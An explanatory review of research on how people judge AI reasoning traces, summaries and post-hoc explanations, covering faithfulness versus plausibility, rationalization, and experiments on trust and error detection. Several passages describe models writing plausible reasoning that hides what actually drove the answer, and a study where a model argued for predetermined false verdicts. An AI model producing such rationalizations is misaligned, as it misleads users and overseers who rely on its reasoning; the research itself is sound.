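# How convincing rationalized AI reasoning is to human readers and researchers

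## What a rationalized reasoning trace is and what readers judge from it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. In 2022 researchers showed that models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps first. In one version of the method, the user only had to add "let's think step by step" to the question. Developers have since built this behavior into their products, and current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek can all generate intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) defines as the sequence of intermediate tokens that a model produces before its final answer. According to OpenAI, the trace may run from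 a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

Researchers introduced reasoning traces to get better answers, but people now also read them as explanations, to decide whether an answer is correct and whether to trust the system that gave it. A trace can contain a good argument for an answer that the model reached for other reasons. Such a trace is a rationalization, and a reader may find it as persuasive as a true account of how the model reached its answer. Finding out how readers respond to rationalizations requires studying people, but Lim and colleagues point out that most evaluations of traces never measured how anyone interprets or checks them.

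### What readers get to see

A user who wants to know why a model gave an answer may see the raw trace, a summary of the trace, or a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification written after the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used all three. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose raw traces anyone can read, answered problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-4o-mini summarized R1's traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments that R1's answers were correct. Because V3 had no part in producing the answers, its arguments need not reflect how R1 reached them. The model that gave an answer can also write a post-hoc explanation, for instance when a user later asks it to justify the answer.

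In 2026 the largest American developers show at most a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models, and it returns a summary only on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers the older o3 and o4-mini models, gives safety as the reason for withholding the raw tokens. Google likewise returns "thought summaries" from its Gemini models if the developer switches them on. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Thinking*, is the most explicit, stating that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought" and that a different model from the one answering writes the summary. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default.

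DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, by contrast, describes an interface that returns the chain of thought itself next to the answer. In the company's sample, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The trace includes "I need to get tomorrow's date first", and the model then calls a function that returns the date. Raw traces are also available from gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models with downloadable parameters, but OpenAI wrote in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models would not offer them "for the time being".

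These guides all describe the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls a model. Chat applications present the reasoning in their own ways. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts it in a drop-down that users can open.

A summary can leave out part of the reasoning trace, and the trace can leave out part of the process that produced the answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it directly because the full text leaves the company only in encrypted form. Summaries can also read like an inner monologue. OpenAI prints a first-person summary of about seventy words for the question "What is the capital of France?" It includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm, though the answer that follows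 is just "The capital of France is Paris."

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about explaining language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They credit the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and object that many researchers measured one property and claimed the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more precisely as convincing people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

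An invented case shows how the two come apart. A student types: "A jacket is 20% off, and at the register the shop takes another 10% off the reduced price. What is the total discount? My teacher says 28%." The model answers 28%, which is correct. Suppose it is also known, as it rarely would be in practice, that the teacher's figure alone settled the answer. Had the student typed 30%, the model would have answered 30%. Any of these traces could stand before the answer:

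| Trace | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| "The teacher's figure is 28%. I am relying on it and have not worked it out myself." | Yes | Yes |
| "teacher 28. jacket register 28. so teacher, 28" | Yes | No |
| "After the first cut the price is 80% of the original. Taking 10% off that leaves 72%, so the discount is 28%." | No | Yes |
| "20 and 10 make 30. Registers round down by 2, so the discount is 28%." | No | No |

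The trace with the correct arithmetic would get full marks in a math class, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the model does when a teacher gets the sum wrong.

Most real cases are less clear-cut. The teacher's figure might have moved the model toward 28% and the arithmetic might have confirmed it, in which case the arithmetic trace is partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree for a related reason. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation and the process differ. They thought it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given kind of task or input.

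Even the degree of faithfulness is hard to measure, because nobody can look up the model's true process and compare. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each of which rests on an assumption. One that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing methods is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation is suspect if it changes when the input and output barely do. Another is that some parts of the input matter more than others, so researchers can test an explanation more directly by erasing the part it presents as decisive and seeing whether the output changes. Changing the teacher's figure to 30% is a similar, counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes one thing and checks how the answer responds. Six years later, the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats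 validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests can give different results across tasks and models.

Unlike older kinds of explanation, a reasoning trace comes before the answer and feeds into it. It may not describe how the model reached the answer, though readers can easily assume that it does. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that had no meaning a person could follow. A model can apparently depend on the tokens being there without depending on what they mean to a reader.

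### Rationalization, mistakes and lies

A rationalization is reasoning text that argues for a conclusion without giving the reasons that led to it. The arithmetic trace in the jacket example is a rationalization, even though every sentence in it is true and the conclusion is correct. The trace with the made-up rounding rule is also a rationalization, but it would persuade few people.

In an honest mistake, the trace shows how the model actually reached its wrong answer. Suppose the student had not mentioned a teacher, and the model had added 20 and 10, written that it was adding them, and answered 30%. A reader who spots the faulty step has found the cause of the error, and correcting that step should correct the answer. Correcting a rationalization, however, may not change the answer. If someone deletes the invented rounding rule, the model will still answer 28%, because it never used the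 rule to reach that answer.

Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false in order to mislead. Rationalizing requires neither that belief nor that aim. People often rationalize sincerely, and a model may write out arithmetic after a discount question only because arithmetic usually follows such questions in its training text. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a simple version of this, in which a system learns from human-written explanations to produce similar text. Its explanations are likely to be plausible, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. A model could also write the arithmetic to hide its reliance on the teacher, which would be much closer to lying. The text could be identical in both cases, so calling a trace a rationalization doesn't establish whether the model intended to mislead.

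*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* draws on the purposes of human explanation, which include teaching, checking that the explainer has understood, assigning blame, justifying, and persuading. A text can persuade very well while serving the other purposes badly, so the paper treats plausibility as an incentive acting on the explainer rather than a merit of the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

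### Four judgments

Someone reading a trace may be trying to answer any of these questions:

- Is the answer right?
- Is each step valid?
- Is this how the model reached the answer?
- What does the text show about the model's honesty or goals?

These judgments need different evidence. Readers can check whether 28% is right against an answer key. They can check whether the steps are valid by confirming that each one follows from the problem and the earlier steps. To find out how the model reached the answer, someone has to experiment on the model, as with the teacher's figure. Claims about honesty or goals are also about how the model would behave elsewhere, so they need evidence from more than one situation.

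Readers easily mistake a plausible trace for a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and AI companies sometimes encourage this. Google advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the thought summaries to see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". This advice is useful to the extent that the trace is faithful and the summary keeps what matters. A plausible summary of an unfaithful trace would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

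A reader can judge an answer correctly without having checked the steps. She may accept 28% because she already knew it or because the model is usually right, and the trace with the rounding rule also ends in the correct number. In mathematics, checking every premise and step is enough to verify the answer. In medicine or law it often is not, because every sentence in a recommendation can be true while the fact that should have decided the case is missing. Checking is also a skill, and the format of a trace can help or hinder it. Lim and colleagues observe that a trace may be accurate, or even faithful, and still make an error hard to find. They therefore test separately whether people understand how a trace fits together, whether they find a planted error in it, and whether their trust matches the evidence in front of them.

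The larger gap is between valid steps and a true account of how the model reached its answer. The jacket arithmetic is a valid proof, but the model wrote it with the answer already fixed by the teacher's figure, and a reader who checks every line will correctly find nothing wrong. Readers can check validity from the trace alone, but faithfulness depends on how the trace relates to the computation behind the answer, which is not on the page. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people cannot judge faithfulness at all by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. That is probably a little too strong for reasoning traces, since a careful reader can tell that something is missing when the steps of a trace lead to 30% and the final answer is 28%. Reading can sometimes expose an unfaithful trace, but finding nothing wrong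 does not show that a trace is faithful, and experimenters have caught real models leaving out what influenced their answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also show that explanations can help people judge a model's answers while being completely wrong about how the model reached them. They imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false claim about what mattered to the model. So a study in which explanations improve people's accuracy shows evidence of their usefulness but not their faithfulness.

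Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants. The student with the jacket loses nothing, since she has a correct answer and a sound proof of it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who does lose something. The judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached it. The judge cannot verify the prediction the way the student can verify a sum. If the model relied on something the explanation leaves out, the judge has no chance to object to it.

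Knowing how a model reached its answer doesn't settle whether the model was honest or what its goals are. Suppose a researcher changes the teacher's figure to 30%, sees the answer change with it, and concludes that the tidy arithmetic was a rationalization. The model may have concealed its reliance on the teacher, or it may simply have produced the usual kind of text for that kind of question. How the trace should affect her opinion of the model depends on how much more often a deceptive model would write such a trace than a merely imitative one would, and she can't learn that from the trace itself.

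## Whether reading the reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

Whether the answer is right is the easiest of the four judgments to study, because researchers can check each reader's verdict against an answer key. In the simplest experiment, one group sees only a model's answer, another sees the same answer with reasoning, and both say whether it is correct. If the reasoning helps, the second group should accept more of the right answers or fewer of the wrong ones.

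### Trust, reliance and false trust

Trust is a person's belief that a system's answers are good, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the system's answer or switching to it from her own. A student with ten minutes left may distrust a chatbot and copy its answer anyway. Published work doesn't always distinguish the two. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, treat the rate at which people's decisions matched an AI's recommendations as a sign of trust, though strictly it measures reliance.

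The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that a reader accepts. False trust, as Palod and colleagues define it, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If 50 out of 100 answers are wrong, she accepts 40 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so her false trust is 25 out of 65, or 38%. If only 10 are wrong, she accepts 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so her false trust falls to about 6%, while her overreliance rate stays at 50%.

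False trust depends on both the reader and how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues chose problems so that half the AI's answers were wrong, because a reader who accepts every answer would score very well if the AI were nearly always right. They found false trust above 40% in every group, but those rates are not estimates of how often ordinary users of a more accurate product accept a wrong answer.

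### Discrimination and acceptance bias

To find out whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, a researcher needs to know how often they accept each kind. Neither rate is enough alone, because a reader could avoid overrelying by rejecting every answer, or avoid missing right answers by accepting every one. The researcher also needs to separate two influences on these rates: discrimination, which is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and acceptance bias, which is a general readiness to say yes.

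Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar, separates them with a simple model. Each answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and she accepts it if it passes her personal threshold. Right answers may strike her as more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, each spreading out in a bell curve. Her discrimination is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. Researchers call it d′ ("d-prime") and calculate it from the acceptance rates:

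d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means that the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The average of the two z-values measures her acceptance bias, which is 0 if she has no leaning and positive if she leans toward yes. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call the result c.)

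Suppose one reader, Ana, accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while another, Ben, accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Both have a d′ of about 1. If half the answers are right, Ana and Ben each judge 67% of all answers correctly. If 90% are right, Ana judges 81% correctly and Ben only 53%, even though their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed.

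A study in which explanations make people more accurate doesn't necessarily show that explanations help them catch mistakes. When the AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, saw this problem in much of the earlier research on AI explanations. In the studies they collected, the AI alone did better than either people alone or people with the AI's help. In one, people alone identified deceptive reviews 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

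### Agreement with answers that are wrong

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, the researchers found no program that could write a reasonable explanation, so one of them condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book to a sentence or two. The book didn't argue for wrong options, so the researcher made up arguments in the same style to show when the AI chose one.

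People did better on all three tasks when they worked with the AI, but explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. Together they got 89% when the AI showed only its confidence and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its prediction. These averages hide two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

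On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone correctly judged the reviews the AI got wrong, so its errors were easy to see. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been correct. They may have noticed the AI failing on easy cases and started to ignore it, in which case the improvement would have come from obvious mistakes and quick feedback rather than from good explanations.

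The explanations in that experiment were highlighted words or a few sentences written by a person. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations written by a language model, GPT-3. The researchers gave GPT-3 news headlines and had it complete either "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", regardless of the facts, so it argued for a verdict they had already picked. They call the result deceptive when the verdict was wrong, which implies nothing about what GPT-3 intended. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw either the verdict alone or the verdict with its explanation, and could then change their rating.

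Wrong labels changed people's beliefs considerably even without an explanation. In the researchers' regressions, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines (coefficient 0.71) and lowered belief in true ones (−1.72). Adding an explanation pushed belief further in the same wrong directions, though by less than the label did (0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones).

The 2024 preprint's study had 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, about half of them on trivia statements. The effects it reports come from the 589 people who rated headlines, and the peer-reviewed version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), gives results only for that group and its 11,780 ratings. Leaving out the trivia was probably wise, because the preprint's sample item treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its example of a deceptive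 explanation correctly says that the box is bright orange.

The claim in both titles, that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, needs more caution than the finding about labels. Danry and colleagues did not preregister that comparison, so they had not committed to it before seeing the data. They also measured persuasion by how far participants' ratings moved. Someone who already doubts a false headline can change her rating more when the AI says the headline is true than when it agrees with her. If participants started out leaning toward the truth, wrong verdicts would have moved them further even with equally good explanations. The researchers also kept only the best of GPT-3's explanations and checked each one by hand, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

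People showed some resistance to bad logic. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. Participants believed a false headline less when its explanation was invalid than when it was valid (a coefficient of −0.35, which the preprint's text wrongly describes as an increase in belief). The researchers found no reliable difference for true headlines that the AI called false. Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking gave no detectable protection.

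Readers can't catch every wrong answer by looking for invalid logic. A valid argument for a wrong answer must have at least one false premise, because a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. A reader who can follow the logic but can't check the facts has no way to find that premise. Someone reading a model's answer in a field she doesn't know is roughly in this position.

### Reasoning traces on problems that readers cannot solve

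To study people in that position, Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates, who would recognize the vocabulary of the engineering entrance problems but usually wouldn't be able to solve them. One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

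Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it, a one-sided post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against. DeepSeek V3 wrote both kinds of explanation. For the one-sided kind, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. In the table below, the acceptance rates and false trust are the paper's figures, and d′ and acceptance bias come from the formulas above.

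| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Acceptance bias | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 40.9% |

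People who saw only the answer did little better than guess. Their d′ of 0.16 implies that they would pick the right answer about 54% of the time if they saw it beside a wrong one. People who read the raw trace had a d′ of 0.57, which implies that they would pick the right answer about 66% of the time and still be wrong in about a third of cases.

The paper's abstract describes reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and says that they increase acceptance of answers regardless of correctness. The table doesn't support this for raw traces. People who read the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Their d′ was also the highest of any group, so the trace seems to have made them both more willing to accept answers and better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The abstract's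 description fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, since people who read it accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, but their d′ was still higher than that of people who saw only the answer.

Palod and colleagues also claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their figures false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to those participants' limited knowledge. That may be the reason, but all five groups had limited knowledge by design, and it doesn't change the direction of the comparison.

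These results don't prove that raw traces help. The main text gives no significance tests or margins of error, and the groups were small, with about 100 judgments behind each acceptance rate. If those judgments were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between two groups would be about 13 or 14 percentage points. Trace readers' acceptance of right answers was 14.6 points higher, just over that margin. For wrong answers, the data are compatible with no effect, or with a rise or fall of more than ten points. The trace readers' advantage in d′ is 0.42, with a margin of about 0.5 either way, so it could be zero.

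These margins are rough, because eight judgments by one person aren't independent. It is also unclear how far the result extends to other problems. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so half of all the judgments about wrong answers were about the same two answers. If R1 happened to write an unusually convincing or unconvincing trace for either, the result could change noticeably. An experiment with about three times as many people per group and a wider set of shared problems would have a reasonable chance of confirming a difference of this size.

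Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided explanation is the only format that improves people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It had the lowest rate of overreliance, but its d′, a measure of that ability, was slightly below that of the raw trace, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The clearest difference was that trace readers accepted answers more often, while readers of two-sided explanations were about as cautious as people who saw only the answer. Someone for whom accepting a wrong answer would be very harmful, such as a patient deciding on a treatment, might reasonably prefer the two-sided format. Where rejecting a right answer is just as harmful, these data don't support choosing it over the trace.

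The two-sided format could work by letting readers compare the strength of the two arguments. R1's answer to the integral was correct, and V3's case against it consisted mostly of possible mistakes, such as that the symmetry rule "might be misapplied" or a factor of one half forgotten. A reader who noticed that these objections were hypothetical would have had some reason to trust the answer. A less attentive reader could have taken them for real problems, which may be why readers of the two-sided format accepted fewer right answers than the trace readers did.

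The study offers a little evidence that traces can help people judge answers to problems they say they can't solve themselves. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, trace readers judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for people who saw only the answer. Trace readers also had the lowest false trust of any group on those problems. Splitting small groups makes the numbers even less certain, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that raw traces only persuade.

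### Solving problems alongside the model

Most users turn to a model for help with a problem of their own, not to grade its answers. Fernandes and colleagues studied this kind of use with 559 people, who each answered ten LSAT-style questions with a chatbot's help. The researchers picked questions on which the models got five right and five wrong, so a participant who always copied the AI would score 5. To score higher, participants had to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one, which is harder than just saying that the AI has made a mistake.

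People who saw only the AI's answer averaged 6.18 out of 10. Those who also saw a reasoning summary averaged 6.11, and those who saw a full trace averaged 5.46. Before the experiment, Fernandes and colleagues predicted that any kind of trace would improve performance. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.83 with summaries, 3.80 with full traces, and 3.61 with the answer alone.

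The result for summaries is more dependable because the people who saw summaries and those who saw only answers used the same model, GPT-5. The summaries slightly increased trust but did not visibly improve performance. The two groups' scores were so close, and the groups so large, that the summaries are unlikely to have raised scores by more than about a quarter of a question or lowered them by more than about 0.4 of a question.

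The drop in scores with full traces was statistically clear, but its cause is uncertain. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's raw traces, so the researchers switched that group to the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on the ten questions, but participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have answered those better. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer, while the other groups saw it automatically. Either difference could have lowered scores even if reading a trace does no harm.

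Another possibility is that a long trace looks like work already done and so discourages people from doing their own. Participants' descriptions of how they worked suggest this may have happened. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Only 20.8% of the full-trace group described working out their own answer first and then comparing it with the AI's, compared with 28.6% of the summary group. This would also help explain why traces did better in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Participants there couldn't solve the engineering problems themselves, so they had little reasoning of their own to give up, whereas LSAT questions need no specialist knowledge. No experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

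### When the reader knows something the model does not

A person's own knowledge matters most when the model lacks it. A doctor may have noticed how a patient walked into the room, or a manager may have met a job applicant when the model has only the applicant's file. Chen and colleagues based an experiment on the second case, in which 752 people studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted which candidates the employer would hire. Every candidate had ratings for education and experience. In the second half, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have. The formula that determined who was hired gave personality fit the most weight, so that people who could see it would, on average, predict more accurately than the AI.

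For each candidate, participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The other groups watched its reasoning appear word by word, in a brief or a longer version that the researchers had adapted from Gemini's output. The two versions had similar effects.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
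|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from seeing personality fit | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Once participants had information that the AI lacked, they overruled it more often, and their accuracy improved in every group. But those who saw the AI's reasoning overruled it less than those who didn't, and the extra information improved their accuracy less. Chen and colleagues describe this as reasoning crowding out human knowledge. Anchoring is an unlikely explanation, since everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Ignorance of the AI's limits is also unlikely, because the researchers had told participants exactly what information it was missing.

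The smaller gain in accuracy slightly overstates the harm. The gain is measured from the first half of the experiment to the second, and Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI had the same information as the participants and made better judgments. A higher starting score leaves a smaller gain even if the final score is no lower. The agreement rates in the second half are more direct evidence. Being able to read the AI's reasoning made people agree with it about four percentage points more often, even though it lacked the most important fact.

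The effect is small and the task is artificial. The agreement rates also don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they can't be used to calculate d′. Still, the experiment isolates a weakness that better reasoning wouldn't remove. The AI's reasoning could be sound given education and experience alone, so checking its steps would not have helped. Readers needed to give enough weight to the fact missing from that reasoning, which they had in front of them.

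### Whether people notice when the reasoning has not helped

Readers could protect themselves if they could tell reasoning that informs them from reasoning that merely sounds good. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces. The explanations rated highest were therefore written by V3, which had no part in producing the answers, while R1's own raw traces were rated lowest.

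These ratings make sense as a measure of plausibility, since V3 wrote tidy arguments of at most 250 words, while R1's traces rambled and repeated checks. They are nearly worthless as a judgment of faithfulness, as we would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about inspecting explanations. R1's traces may or may not have been faithful, but V3's arguments could not have been.

Nearly all of the trace readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from cases where they said the raw trace hadn't helped. They called the trace helpful in 113 of 200 cases, and in those they accepted 55 of 62 right answers (89%) and 43 of 51 wrong ones (84%), for a d′ of about 0.2. In the 87 cases where they called it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers (53%) and 11 of 49 wrong ones (22%), for a d′ of about 0.8. These counts are reconstructed from the paper's percentages.

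Palod and colleagues suggest that a poor-looking trace makes people suspicious, and that this suspicion is usually justified because most of those traces accompany wrong answers. If so, a messy trace helps readers notice that a model is struggling, and a summary that tidies it up could remove that warning. But participants rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct, so they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer. The counts therefore can't establish that feeling helped by a trace caused anyone's mistakes.

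Reading the reasoning did not help people judge their own performance either. After the ten LSAT questions, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many they had got right and offered a small bonus for an exact guess. The average guess was 7.92 with the answer alone, 8.07 with a summary and 7.91 with a full trace. People who saw the full trace had done worse but guessed about the same, so they overestimated their scores by 2.44 questions on average, compared with 1.74 for people who saw only answers. Within each group, people's guesses were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

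Confidence on single questions was slightly more informative. Between a question they got right and one they got wrong, participants were more confident about the right one roughly 59% of the time when they saw only the answer, 56% with a full trace and 59% with a summary. Chance would be 50%. The differences between the groups were well within sampling error, and reading the reasoning did not make people noticeably better at knowing when they were right.

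Fernandes and colleagues also examined what might link the reasoning traces to overestimation. Participants who saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Trust had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for enjoyment. The researchers measured all of this in one session and varied only the format of the reasoning, so enjoyment might have caused the overestimation or merely accompanied it. People may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they felt they were doing well.

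The participants who saw reasoning also rated their confidence in the model's answers from 0 to 100. The average was 78 with full traces and 77 with summaries, although the model was wrong on half the questions.

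## How length, tone and format change what readers believe

A language model can justify the same answer briefly or at length, with or without hedges, and with or without sources. Any of these choices could raise readers' acceptance bias, but a feature of the text can improve their discrimination only if it differs between right and wrong answers. For example, if a model hedged more when it was wrong, readers who watched for hedging would catch some of its errors. If it sounded equally sure of every answer, its tone might still persuade readers, but it wouldn't help them judge which answers were right.

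### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations while keeping the answers the same. They showed each of 179 people 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions came from a multiple-choice benchmark covering school and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The models wrote their explanations after choosing an answer, so these were post-hoc rather than reasoning traces.

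The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length made a difference than if it didn't. For short explanations against none, it was over 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

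The longer explanations made participants more inclined to accept answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, where chance is 50%. The data were about four times more likely if these two conditions did not differ than if they did.

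These participants mostly couldn't use the extra reasons in longer explanations, though a reader who knew the subject might have. On the multiple-choice questions, they also picked their own answers, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Length may also matter less once readers have a fair amount of text. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, the brief and longer versions of the AI's reasoning had almost the same effect on agreement, and Fernandes and colleagues found that people trusted summaries and full traces about equally. Neither study isolated length, but they give little reason to think that a ten-page trace persuades much better than a one-page trace.

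### Stated certainty and timing

Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the models' output was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty for all three models, with every Bayes factor above 100. But the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the models' actual confidence, so following it could not make anyone more accurate.

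The researchers measured each model's real confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, this probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the models' ordinary explanations managed only 59% or 60%. So the models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations mostly didn't convey.

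Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the judgments where the two already matched. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations, for all three models. The simulation reused existing data and was not a new experiment. It also didn't show people getting better at answering the questions themselves, since they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one.

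Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 participants six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with a model's answer and a step-by-step rationale. The researchers ended the rationale with one added sentence, either confident or hesitant, or added nothing. Participants accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% after a hesitant one. Their confidence in their own decisions followed the same order, at 5.96, 5.59 and 5.31 out of 7.

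The answers appear to have been correct throughout, since the researchers varied only the rationale. If so, the hesitant sentence made people reject about seven more correct answers in every hundred. The experiment doesn't show how many wrong answers a confident sentence would have led them to accept.

Sun and colleagues also varied when the rationale appeared. One group saw it immediately, another after a delay, and a third only when they pressed a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is about nine or ten points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

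In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) delayed an AI assistant's advice when a participant's trust in it was low. They displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, though the assistant did no extra thinking. The delay had little effect on how well people used the advice.

### A reason of any kind

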